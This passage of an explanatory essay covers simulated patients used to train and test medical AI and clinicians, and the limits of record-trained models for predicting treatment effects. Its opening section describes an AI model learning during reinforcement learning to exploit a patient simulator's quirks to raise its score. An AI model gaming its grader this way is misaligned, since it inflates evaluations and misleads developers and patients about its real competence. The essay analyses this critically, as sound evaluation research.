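Some developers now use simulated patients to train medical AI as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that score well. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026) applied this to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model played the doctor in consultations of up to 60 messages, based on 57,000 generated cases. Another Gemini model played the patient, and an automatic grader scored the diagnosis, the treatment plan, the communication and the safety of the advice.

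One of the simulated patients, Wendi, has swollen lips. She takes "a blood pressure pill" and will name it only if the doctor asks directly. The name matters because one common type of blood pressure drug can cause this swelling. A program that asks will get a higher score, so it learns to ask, which is a good habit with any patient. But if simulated patients always answer direct questions correctly, the program also learns to trust the answers, even though a real patient might name a pill she stopped taking last year.

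This makes a biased simulator more harmful in training than in testing. A program being tested encounters the simulator's quirks only by accident, but during training it goes through thousands of consultations in which exploiting a quirk raises its score. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. If the developer then tests the program on the same simulator, the score will also reflect whatever the program has learned about the simulator.

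As precautions, Liévin and colleagues trained the program on difficult patients as well as agreeable ones, and tested it on cases it hadn't seen. With the difficult patients, the share of good diagnoses rose from 81 to 88 percent, and the program missed 31 percent fewer warning signs. Clinicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which program had produced which, and preferred the trained program's in 87.6 percent of pairs. It also did better in tests that other teams had built.

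The last result is the most reassuring, because a trick that works on only one simulator should fail on another. But simulators can share faults, and one of the outside tests, CRAFT-MD, was the source of the Oxford prompt, so doing well on it is weak evidence about performance with real people. The clinicians' verdict is stronger evidence, because they can tell a sensible question from a pointless one. However, they were reading conversations with simulated patients and couldn't know how a real person would have replied.

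The paper also points out that reinforcement learning has worked in other fields, such as robotics, even when the simulation was imperfect. But engineers can test the result on a real robot. The equivalent here is a study with patients, which Liévin and colleagues say is still necessary. Midhun Parakkal Unni, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, made a similar point about other systems that developers had tested on simulated patients. He wrote that machine learning generally performs poorly in situations unlike those it trained on, and called large-scale testing in the real world "an absolute necessity".

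### From actors to a clinic

Google's AMIE, a research system that holds medical consultations by text, has been tested with both simulated and real patients. In earlier studies, actors played the patients, and AMIE did as well as primary care doctors or better. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Patients with an urgent appointment talked to AMIE up to five days beforehand while a physician watched the screen. Their own doctor received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

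AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who completed both steps, and ranked it first for 55. Physicians who didn't know whether the diagnoses came from AMIE or the doctors rated them about equally highly. They also found no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the treatment plans, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. Practicality and value for money are hard to assess with actors, who never have to follow the plan or pay for it.

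So the results were broadly consistent with the promising earlier studies. The evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, though, because most of the doctors who answered the survey had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. A doctor who has just read "sinusitis" may be more inclined to diagnose it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases.

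The patients were also an easy group. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed to take part. They had to speak English as their main language and have a computer, because the study did not allow phones. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. More than half of the participants were extremely confident about filling in medical forms. In these respects they resembled the articulate patients that simulators tend to produce, so the study could easily have missed a weakness like the one in the antidepressant program.

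The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 percent. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the physicians stepped in three times to correct or clarify something. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later version of the study in *The Lancet*, puts the number as high as six.

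Real patients also behaved in ways a case file would not have predicted. Two had to leave the study because they turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on their chart, one with a pregnancy and the other with mental health. A simulated patient normally has the problem its developer gave it.

None of this measures the criterion validity of the actors, because too much else differed. AMIE was running on a different model, it was preparing for a visit instead of replacing one, and the illnesses were whatever the patients in Boston had. An experiment that does measure it would be fairly cheap to run, because Brodeur and colleagues already have the transcripts and final diagnoses of 98 real patients. They could turn each one into a case, have actors and language models play the patient with the same version of AMIE, and count how often AMIE reached the same diagnosis as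 it had with the real patient. The cases would have to draw on the medical charts as well as the transcripts. A transcript contains only what the patient chose to tell AMIE, so a simulated patient built from it alone would have no other facts to reveal or withhold.

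## Does practice with simulated patients make clinicians better with real ones?

Nobody has yet shown that practice with language-model patients makes clinicians better with real ones. Small trials suggest this practice can improve how learners talk to actors playing patients, at least when the software also gives feedback. None of those trials included a follow-up of how the learners treated patients in a clinic.

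The evidence for any kind of training forms a ladder. Each rung tells us more than the one below it and costs more to reach:

1. Learners like the practice or feel more confident after it.
2. They do better with the simulated patient.
3. They do better with a standardized patient or in an examination.
4. They behave differently with real patients.
5. Their patients do better.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A student might enjoy interviewing the simulated Teresa and learn to ask about her father's heart attack, then forget to ask real patients about family history when the clinic is running an hour late. Even a doctor who always asks will help patients only if the answers change what she does.

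### Actors sent into clinics

Researchers have come closest to observing ordinary practice by sending standardized patients into clinics unannounced. The doctors agree in advance that an actor may visit but don't know which patient is the actor. Afterwards the actor marks on a checklist what the doctor asked, examined and advised.

*Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002) tested whether these checklists were accurate. The researchers trained 45 professional actors, each to play one of eight cases, such as diabetes with early kidney damage, and hid a recorder on them. For 40 visits, a trained assessor scored the transcript on the same items the actor had scored. The two agreed on 91 percent of 1,258 items. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the actor had marked an item as done and the assessor had not, probably because the researchers had told the actors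 to give doctors the benefit of the doubt.

But the doctors reported spotting the actor in 27 of those 40 visits. A doctor who knows she is being assessed may be more thorough than usual, so the checklists could be accurate records of unusually good consultations. However, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes three studies that found low detection rates.

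The same group used actors to check two cheaper ways of judging doctors, the medical record of the visit and the vignette. A vignette is a written or computerised case in which the doctor states what they would ask, examine and prescribe. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports the first study, with 20 doctors and eight cases. In *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004), Peabody, Luck and colleagues repeated it with 116 doctors at four sites.

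| Share of recommended care provided, according to | 20 doctors (2000) | 116 doctors (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Actors' checklists | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical records | 65.6% | 63% |

Records probably scored lowest because doctors don't write down everything they do. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) mentions a related study in which records correctly noted patients' secondary diagnoses only 27 percent of the time. The vignettes did better, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to assess doctors with simulated patients. In the 2004 study, the vignette was a simulated patient on a screen, and its average score was within 5 points of what the actors recorded in the clinic.

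These studies validated actors and vignettes as ways of assessing doctors, which doesn't show that either teaches them well. Peabody and colleagues also did not determine whether the patients of low-scoring doctors were in worse health.

Teaching may also fail to change what doctors do in everyday practice. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* describes 97 visits to clinics in rural China by actors portraying patients with symptoms of diabetes. The clinicians completed only 17 percent of the recommended questions and examinations. The "know-do gap" is the difference between what clinicians know they should do and what they do. If clinicians know the right questions but don't ask them, practice that only teaches the questions may make no difference.

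### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of practice alone, reported in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* They recruited 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain for a 75-minute session. Each counsellor had a ten-minute text conversation with one simulated client, practised for 20 minutes with a second, and then talked to a third for ten minutes.

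The researchers randomly divided the counsellors into two groups. Both groups practised, but only one could read feedback from another language model on each message they had sent, often with a suggested alternative. No group spent those 20 minutes doing something other than practising.

To measure skill, the researchers trained software to label the counsellors' messages for strong empathy, strong questions, strong reflections (in which the counsellor restates something the client has expressed) and poor suggestions. The table shows how the share of each changed from the first conversation to the third, in percentage points.

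| Type of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Counsellors who practised without feedback became less empathetic. Louie and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, the simulated clients reacted no differently to an empathetic message than to any other, so nothing in the practice encouraged empathy. By contrast, the researchers had told the clients to resist suggestions, and both groups of counsellors learned to make fewer poor ones. Second, the third client was less open about her feelings, which led counsellors to ask for information instead of offering sympathy.

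If the second reason is right, some of the fall had nothing to do with the practice. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, because both met the same clients in the same order. Empathy was also the only skill for which that difference was too large to attribute to chance. The feedback group's before-and-after scores for reflections and questions did improve, as the paper reports, but the other group also improved slightly, so the study doesn't establish that feedback was responsible.

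The group without feedback also became more confident in its listening and questioning skills even as its empathy fell, which is a good reason not to treat learners' confidence as evidence of skill.

The study measured skill only with simulated clients, so it belongs on the second rung. The feedback model and the labelling software were also trained on the same expert comments, so the feedback may partly have taught counsellors to give responses the software would label favourably. Louie and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to real clients. They compare it with similar-sized gains from human supervision during role-play, but similar gains on a simulator need not mean similar gains in a clinic.

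### Trials with actors and examinations

Much of the other research provides weaker evidence. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* reviews 39 studies, typically with 10 to 50 students each, and rates their risk of bias as moderate. Many of the results describe the software, such as how often it invented facts, and others describe how students felt. In one study of 69 people, average comfort rose from 61 to 76 percent after practice. Only a few studies report examination scores.

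A larger trial also relied on learners' opinions. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared actors with an AI patient that students could speak to. The 378 students rated their own communication skills higher after both kinds of practice, but the AI patient did slightly worse than the actors. Students may be able to tell which practice felt useful without being able to judge their own skill accurately.

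Three randomised trials published in 2026 used harder tests. Haut, Hasan and colleagues taught clinicians and students how to talk to people with advanced cancer (*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*). Dang, Luong and colleagues taught history-taking to beginner medical students in Vietnam (*Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students*). Wang, Duggal and colleagues followed medical students in Britain over an academic year (*Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*).

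| Trial | Learners | What the comparison group did | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haut and colleagues | 51 | Read about the same skills for 30 minutes | Video calls with actors | AI group improved by 9 points more out of 100 |
| Dang and colleagues | 67 | Practised with human standardized patients | Course examination | 6.5 out of 10 for the AI group, 6.3 for the other; no significant difference |
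| Wang, Duggal and colleagues | 50 | Had the usual teaching only | Yearly examination | No significant difference |

The cancer trial is the strongest evidence that skills learned with a program can carry over to conversations with a human. Four raters scored videos of the calls without knowing which group a learner was in or whether the call came before or after the training. The actors also gave scores, but they knew the order of the calls. Because the comparison group only did reading, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI patient from the effect of its feedback, or show that the program works better than half an hour of practice with a classmate.

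The Vietnamese trial made the more demanding comparison, between an AI patient and a person, and found no sign that students learned less from the AI. However, it randomised four whole classes rather than individual students, so one good teacher or one keen class could have hidden a real difference. The students taught with human patients were also nearly two years older on average.

In the British trial, the researchers asked students to complete at least ten 20-minute sessions with the AI patient on top of their normal teaching, which should have given the extra practice a fair chance to help. But with 22 students in one group and 28 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for a few hours of practice. Wang, Duggal and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial of 56 students, in which those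 who practised with GPT scored 87 in an examination, compared with 74 for those who practised by role-play. Results in this area are mixed, and most of the trials are too small to explain why.

There is much less evidence from real wards. *AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 study in Singapore in which nursing students practised with an AI patient before their clinical placements. The researchers then interviewed clinical instructors about how well the students communicated. The study had 24 students, six teachers and no control group, so it couldn't show whether the practice made a difference.

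### How practice could teach bad habits

Learners tend to repeat whatever works on the patient in front of them, which is a problem if the wrong things work. Language-model patients are often too easily convinced, as the physicians in Cook and colleagues' study complained. *CandorMD* (Lin, Sabour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which doctors practise telling patients about medical errors, and reports that a model simply told to play a patient tends to be overly agreeable.

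A simulated patient who agrees too easily can reward a doctor who is persuasive but careless. Suppose 80 percent of real patients take a new tablet if the doctor has first asked about their worries, and 50 percent do if the doctor has only made a good case for it. If simulated patients agree to take it 95 percent of the time either way, a student who never asks about worries gets the same rate of agreement in less time. An automatic grader that counted agreement as success would reinforce the habit of not asking.

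Simulated patients can also answer poor questions too fully. In *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients*, Qu, Xu and colleagues found that their simulated patient had limited ability to discriminate when questions were leading or low-quality. A student who asks "No pain at night, then?" should learn less than one who asks what the nights are like. If both get the same full answer, the first student has no reason to improve the question.

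Making simulated patients more resistant creates a different problem. One of the counsellors in Louie and colleagues' study thought the simulated client kept repeating polite refusals. This counsellor said real people would soon call the suggestion a good idea "just to get you to shut up". A learner who has only met open refusals may mistake that kind of agreement for sincere agreement. Simulated patients who are too alike could also teach students to stop looking for exceptions.

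No study has shown clinicians carrying a habit of this kind over to real patients, but none of the trials recorded consultations with real patients, so they could not have detected one. The nearest evidence is that counsellors' empathy with simulated clients fell after 20 minutes of practice without feedback.

### Does a practice patient need to be realistic?

Teachers could reply that practice works by giving learners the right challenge and feedback, and that a simulated patient can provide both without being realistic in every way. *Scaling Multimodal Agentic AI in Medical Education* (2026) calls this functional fidelity, meaning that the simulation makes learners think as the real task requires. Students and general practitioners in that study interviewed an AI patient with blood in her urine, and rated its realism 3 out of 5 and its educational value 4. Like the ratings students gave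 AIPatient, these are only opinions, but they show that learners can find a simulated patient useful without finding it lifelike.

In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that a plausible conversation is not enough. Their system adds a tutor that prompts students during the interview without revealing the diagnosis. They randomly assigned 100 medical students to this system or to structured materials that revealed the same cases step by step. In a later examination, the students with the tutor scored 71.8 percent and the others scored 55.6 percent. The students with the tutor also expressed empathy more often but were no better at making the diagnosis.

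That is a large difference, but the examination was itself an interview with an AI patient. Only one group had already practised on such patients, so familiarity with the software could explain some of the difference. The cancer trial supports the reply better. Its simulated patient combined scripted templates with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model even when the trial took place, and learners still did better with human actors after practising with it.

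The reply is persuasive about accents, faces and choice of words, but weaker about how the simulated patient responds to the skill being taught. A simulated patient for practising empathy can have a flat voice, but should tell more to a kind doctor than to a brusque one. Feedback can make up for a patient that doesn't do this, as it seems to have done for the novice counsellors.

But the feedback can be wrong too. Some of those counsellors found it contradictory, and others found that it required empathy in nearly every message. One with experience of addiction thought it left out the danger to a client's children, and said that in a real case they would have called child protection services. A learner who followed such feedback could become more sympathetic but fail to act on serious risks.

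### A trial with real patients

A trial of whether skills practiced with simulated patients carry over to real ones could recruit doctors who are starting to train as general practitioners, because they see many patients and are still forming habits. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would have the usual teaching, the second would add ten hours of practice with a language-model patient and feedback, and the third would add ten hours with actors and the same kind of feedback. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the extra practice helps, and comparing the last two would show how the language-model patient compares with actors.

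Two months later, researchers would record ten ordinary consultations by each doctor, with the patients' consent. Raters who didn't know which group a doctor was in would score the recordings. The scoring should include behaviour that an agreeable patient does not reward, such as finding out what worries the patient before recommending a treatment.

The number of doctors depends on how much consultations vary. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and a fifth of the variance comes from lasting differences between doctors. The average of ten consultations then has this variance:

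225 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 63

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 63 / 4² ≈ 62 doctors

That makes 186 doctors and 1,860 recordings. With one recording per doctor, each group would need about 221 doctors. Showing that the program is almost as good as actors would take an even larger trial. If the two were equally good, ruling out a disadvantage of more than 2 points would take about 247 doctors in each group, even with ten recordings per doctor.

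Each doctor should also see a few unannounced actors, because real patients differ, whereas an actor can bring every doctor the same problem. One actor could politely accept a prescription for a tablet she doesn't intend to take, and explain why only if the doctor asks. A doctor who had practiced with overly agreeable simulated patients would probably miss this. Researchers should ask the doctors whether they spotted the actors, because doctors in California often did. If the actors' scores ranked the three groups in the same order as the recordings of real patients did, that would also be some evidence that later trials could rely on actors alone.

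To learn whether patients benefit, researchers could ask them a few days after a visit what the doctor had advised, and check whether they had collected any new prescription. Insurance records can also show costs and later care. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey, gave the doctors feedback, and examined insurance claims for effects on later care. They compared these practices with others of similar size in the same counties, but did not assign practices to the feedback at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

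## Can a model trained on patient records say what another treatment would have done?

A model trained only on patient records usually can't predict what another treatment would have done. The best of these models forecast illness about as well as tools built for a single outcome, but they forecast what happens to patients who get the treatment their doctors chose. As with the stents in Teresa's example, doctors often choose sicker patients for a treatment, so a model can forecast correctly and still be badly wrong about the treatment's effect.

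### From a medical history to possible futures

Developers build these models in much the same way as language models. They turn each patient's record into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses and test results, and train the model to predict the next event from the earlier ones. To make a forecast, they give the model one patient's history, and each run generates one possible future by adding events one at a time, drawing each at random according to the predicted probabilities.

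*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a model called Delphi-2M. It takes a person's diagnoses, the age at which each first appeared, and their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, and gives a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. Suppose Teresa's rates add up to 1 in 500 per day, and heart attacks account for a tenth of that. Her next event will then come after 500 days on average, with a one in ten chance that it is a heart attack. The software draws an event and a waiting time at random from these rates, adds them to her history, recalculates the rates and draws again. If 120 of 1,000 futures simulated this way include a heart attack within five years, her forecast risk is 12 percent.

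The researchers trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 British volunteers in UK Biobank. They measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), which for a given disease is the chance that someone who went on to develop it had a higher predicted risk than someone of the same sex and similar age who did not. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 on participants left out of its training data, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. On 1.93 million Danes, with no retraining, it averaged 0.67. The closest British comparison is 0.69, from predicting UK Biobank participants' later diagnoses, so accuracy was only slightly lower in Denmark.

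Shmatko and colleagues' model roughly matched the risk scores that doctors use for heart disease and dementia, though for diabetes it did worse than a single blood test. The futures it simulates for individuals are much less reliable than the disease rates it predicts. When the researchers simulated people's lives from the age of 60, about 17 percent of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13 percent for predictions from age and sex alone.

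Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned reflect how records were kept. UK Biobank had no hospital records for some participants at some times, and hospitals diagnose nearly all cases of blood poisoning. Delphi-2M therefore predicts a rate of blood poisoning eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people without it. This may improve the forecast, but going to hospital does not multiply the risk by eight.

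Delphi-2M cannot predict what a drug would do, because its vocabulary contains no treatments. Newer models include them. *SurvivEHR*, trained on the records of 23 million British primary-care patients, covers medicines and tests as well as diagnoses. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an intensive-care model, is the most useful successor for this question because its developers tested its response to treatments as well as its forecasts. They trained it on the records of 127,332 patients at a Massachusetts hospital group, including vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator settings and drug orders.

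TWICE generates 50 possible futures for each patient, starting 24 hours into the stay. If the patient is put on a ventilator within a day in 23 of them, the forecast risk is 46 percent. Its average AUC was 0.836 over 19 outcomes, including low blood pressure, kidney injury and death. The researchers trained 144 conventional models on those same outcomes, and the best of them averaged 0.834. TWICE can update its forecast as the record grows. For one patient, the forecast risk of needing a ventilator stayed at or below 26 percent for more than a day, then rose to 86 percent about two hours before staff recorded ventilation.

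### A useless drug that appears to kill

A hypothetical hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones. Forty percent of the severely ill patients and 10 percent of the mildly ill ones die whether or not they receive a certain drug, because the drug has no effect. The doctors don't know this, so they give it mainly to the patients they are most worried about.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
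|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| **All** | **100** | **34** | **100** | **16** |

Suppose the doctors judge severity by looking at the patient and never write it down. A model trained on these records will learn that 34 percent of patients on the drug die, and 16 percent of the others. Among the next 200 patients, the death rates are again about 34 and 16 percent. The model is well calibrated, so no test of its forecasts on new records from this hospital will reveal a problem.

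Suppose someone uses the model to estimate what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. They delete the drug from the patient's record, and the forecast risk of dying falls from 34 to 16 percent. The forecast falls only because the patient now looks like someone the doctors were less worried about, so the drop doesn't show that the drug more than doubled the patient's risk.

Severity is a confounder here because it affects both who gets the treatment and who dies. When the confounder is the reason for prescribing, epidemiologists call the problem "confounding by indication". It can hide a real benefit. If the drug cut everyone's risk of death by a quarter, 25.5 percent of the patients given it would die, which is still more than the 16 percent of patients who die without it. A hospital that believed the model and stopped using the drug would see deaths rise from about 42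 to 50 in every 200 patients.

The forecasts also stay correct only while the doctors keep prescribing in the same way. If the hospital started giving the useless drug to everyone, 25 percent of treated patients would die, but the model would still predict 34 percent.

Larger datasets and more realistic simulated futures don't help with this. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a hospital simulator whose rates of diagnoses, drug orders and tests have a correlation above 0.98 with the real rates. The model in the example would reproduce its hospital's rates just as well. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) concludes that a model trained on over 400 million record entries can serve as a counterfactual simulator for individual patients. That claim needs evidence about treatment effects, which realistic timelines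 cannot provide.

Recording severity would solve the problem in the example, because 40 percent of severe patients die with or without the drug, and the drug makes no difference among mild patients either. But the measure of severity has to be accurate. Suppose a laboratory test classifies severity correctly in 80 percent of patients. Among patients with the same test result, the death rate is still 13 percentage points higher for those on the drug, down from 18, so using the test removes only about a quarter of the error.

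### Giving a model the wrong treatment

Lyu and colleagues checked whether TWICE had this problem. They took patients at a moment when doctors commonly choose a treatment, such as when a blood test shows high potassium. In one set of simulated futures they inserted a drug order into the record, and in the other they blocked the drugs being compared. The records were identical before the order, so any later difference came from how the model responded to it.

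The researchers had decided in advance which effects should appear. TWICE reproduced the drugs' side effects, and an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But TWICE failed on the values that doctors prescribe the drugs to correct. For those values, the forecast moved in the same direction under the right treatment as under one that should push the value the wrong way, as insulin would in a patient whose blood sugar is already low.

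It makes sense that the model did better on side effects. Doctors order a drug to correct a particular value, so the order is a sign that the value is abnormal and that somebody has noticed. They seldom order a drug because of its side effects, so the records are less misleading about those. The model's data may also lack much of a doctor's reasoning, because they include the fact that staff wrote a note but not what the note contained.

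TWICE would have looked much better if it had not also been tested with the opposite treatment. A model that has learned only that abnormal values tend to return to normal after doctors intervene will predict improvement whichever drug someone inserts, and it will be correct when the drug is the right one. Lyu and colleagues also describe an earlier model, FlatASCEND, that predicted the direction of 6 out of 10 drug effects correctly but failed its test with a treatment that should have had no effect. Random guessing would get at least 6 out of 10 right more than a third of the time.

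### When records are enough

Researchers can identify a treatment's effect from patient records if three assumptions hold. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Researchers can't confirm this from the records alone, because the records don't show whether a relevant factor was left out.

The second is overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. Patients of every relevant kind must have had some chance of getting each treatment. If the hospital gave the drug to all 100 severe patients, the records would contain no severe patient without it. The model would still forecast how a severe patient would do without the drug, but only by extrapolating from mild patients. Researchers can check for overlap by counting how many patients of each kind got each treatment, although the counts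 quickly become small when they define the kinds by many characteristics.

The treatment must also be well defined, such as "ten milligrams of this drug every morning." "A lower body mass" is too vague because people lose weight through exercise, surgery or cancer, which affect survival differently. Delphi-2M correctly predicts how disease rates differ between people with high and low body mass, and a user could easily change that entry in someone's history and get a new forecast. But Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the patterns their model has learned as causes that could be used to change a person's future health.

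### Refuting a twin without certifying it

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) work out what we can still learn from records without assuming that confounding is absent. They call a twin "interventionally correct" if, for every possible sequence of treatments, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as real outcomes would if similar patients all received that sequence. The twin need not predict any one patient's course exactly.

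No quantity of records is enough to establish that a twin is correct in this sense. Without the severity column, the hospital records fit two explanations equally well. In the true one, the drug does nothing. In the other, all 200 patients are equally ill and the drug raises their risk of death from 16 to 34 percent. A twin built on either explanation would match every record. The two twins would differ only in their predictions of what would have happened to patients under the treatment they did not get. Cornish and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever some patients did not receive the treatment in question. This is a standard result in statistics, but they think it is less well known among people who build digital twins.

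Records can, however, prove a twin wrong. Suppose a twin predicts what the death rate would have been if all 200 patients had received the drug. Of the 100 who did receive it, 34 died. Of the other 100, anywhere from none to all might have died on the drug. The death rate must therefore lie between 34/200, or 17 percent, and 134/200, or 67 percent. A twin that predicts 10 percent is wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat. But this test can't distinguish a twin that predicts 25 percent, the correct answer, from one that predicts 60 percent.

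The econometrician Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. If a share p of patients received the treatment, their average outcome was m, and the outcome can only range from L to H, then:

p × m + (1 − p) × L ≤ average outcome if everyone were treated ≤ p × m + (1 − p) × H

The bounds are often too wide to be of much use. In the example, the death rate if nobody received the drug is between 8 and 58 percent. The drug could be preventing up to 41 deaths per 100 patients or causing up to 59, so we can't tell from the bounds whether it helps.

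The bounds become even wider when doctors adjust treatment every hour, because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues address this by looking at groups in which the sequence is common. Perhaps only 5 percent of all patients get a high dose of a drug for four hours running, so the gap between the bounds is 95 percent of the possible range. But among patients whose blood pressure stays low for as long as they are on that sequence, perhaps 60 percent complete it, which reduces the gap to 40 percent. If a doctor departs from the sequence at the third hour, the calculation assigns that patient the worst possible outcome for one bound and the best possible outcome for the other.

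The researchers tried this on Pulse, an open-source simulator that computes the body's responses from equations. The real data covered the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis in Boston. The treatments were 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 5 percent of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses and the rest to test them. Each hypothesis stated that Pulse's average for some quantity, in some group of patients and under some sequence of treatments, did not go past one of the bounds.

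Pulse failed at least one test on 10 of the 14 quantities, even after a correction for the large number of tests. For chloride in the blood, 24 of 94 hypotheses failed, and for sodium, 21 of 94. Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer could use this pattern to decide which equations to fix, and a doctor would know which outputs to distrust.

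Only 2 of the 154 hypotheses about systolic blood pressure failed, but the test can't show whether Pulse simulates blood pressure well or the bounds were too wide to detect its errors. With Manski's original bounds, only 1 of 46 hypotheses about chloride failed, but the choice of bounds doesn't affect how accurately Pulse simulates chloride.

Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. The test showed that its bicarbonate levels were wrong in one group of patients, although they were close to the recorded ones, and found no error in another group where they were further from the records. Patients who received a treatment may not be typical of those who could have received it, so a correct twin's predictions should sometimes differ from the records. The method needs only the simulator's outputs, so developers could also use it on a model like TWICE.

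### Checking predictions against randomised trials

Randomized trial results are the best available check on a model's predicted effects, because random assignment prevents confounding. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) checked their model, HealthFormer, this way in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*. They trained it on data from more than 15,000 people with unusually detailed measurements, including sleep, body scans and continuous glucose readings. For each published trial, they created a group of synthetic patients resembling the participants, added the treatment to the synthetic patients' histories, and compared the predicted effect with the trial's result.

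The predicted direction was right in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted size fell inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval in 30. These results are much better than FlatASCEND's. But if every prediction had equalled the true effect, about 39 should have fallen inside, so the model probably gets the size wrong in a good share of cases. The direction is also easy to get right for treatments whose effects are well known, such as statins, which lower cholesterol. A more demanding test would include treatments that looked good in records but failed in trials.

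HealthFormer also predicted individual changes in a nutrition trial of 200 people. Its predictions for diastolic blood pressure had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual changes over six months. However, the model had received each person's glucose readings and food diary for those six months, as well as any measurements taken along the way. This makes the result less relevant to treatment effects, because a doctor choosing a diet has only the measurements from the start. With only those measurements, the average correlation across the main outcomes was 0.39, compared with 0.64 with all the data.

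A trial can also test whether a model correctly predicts which patients will benefit from a treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a drug will prevent 10 deaths per 100 in half of a trial's participants and none in the other half. The researchers make these predictions from data collected before treatment, then compare the drug and control groups within each half. If the drug prevents 5 deaths per 100 in both halves, the model's prediction of the average effect is correct, but doctors can't use the model to decide whom to treat.

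### Emulating a trial from records

Where no trial exists, researchers can try to imitate one with a target trial emulation. They write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments they will compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. They then find patients in the records who fit the protocol, and adjust for recorded differences between the treatment groups.

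The protocol prevents some mistakes. Suppose researchers count people as treated if they started a drug within a year of a heart attack, and measure survival from the heart attack. People who died in the first month had little time to start the drug, so they tend to be counted as untreated, and the drug appears to save lives. An emulation avoids this by measuring survival from the treatment decision. It still can't correct for unrecorded confounders.

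*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 emulations of real trials and compared their results with those of the trials.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
| Both results, with their intervals, on the same side of no effect | 50% | 58% |
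| Correlation between the estimates | 0.58 | 0.83 |

On average the emulations were neither more nor less favourable than the trials, which is encouraging. But the first row makes agreement look closer than it was. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the formula for this measure:

Z = (trial estimate − emulation estimate) / √(trial variance + emulation variance)

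The two results count as agreeing if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts the death rate by 20 percent and an emulation finds no effect. If both have a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for such ratios, Z is about −1.6, so they count as agreeing, even though the difference would matter to a patient deciding whether to take the drug. The criterion in the third row has the opposite weakness, because a small study can fail it through imprecision alone.

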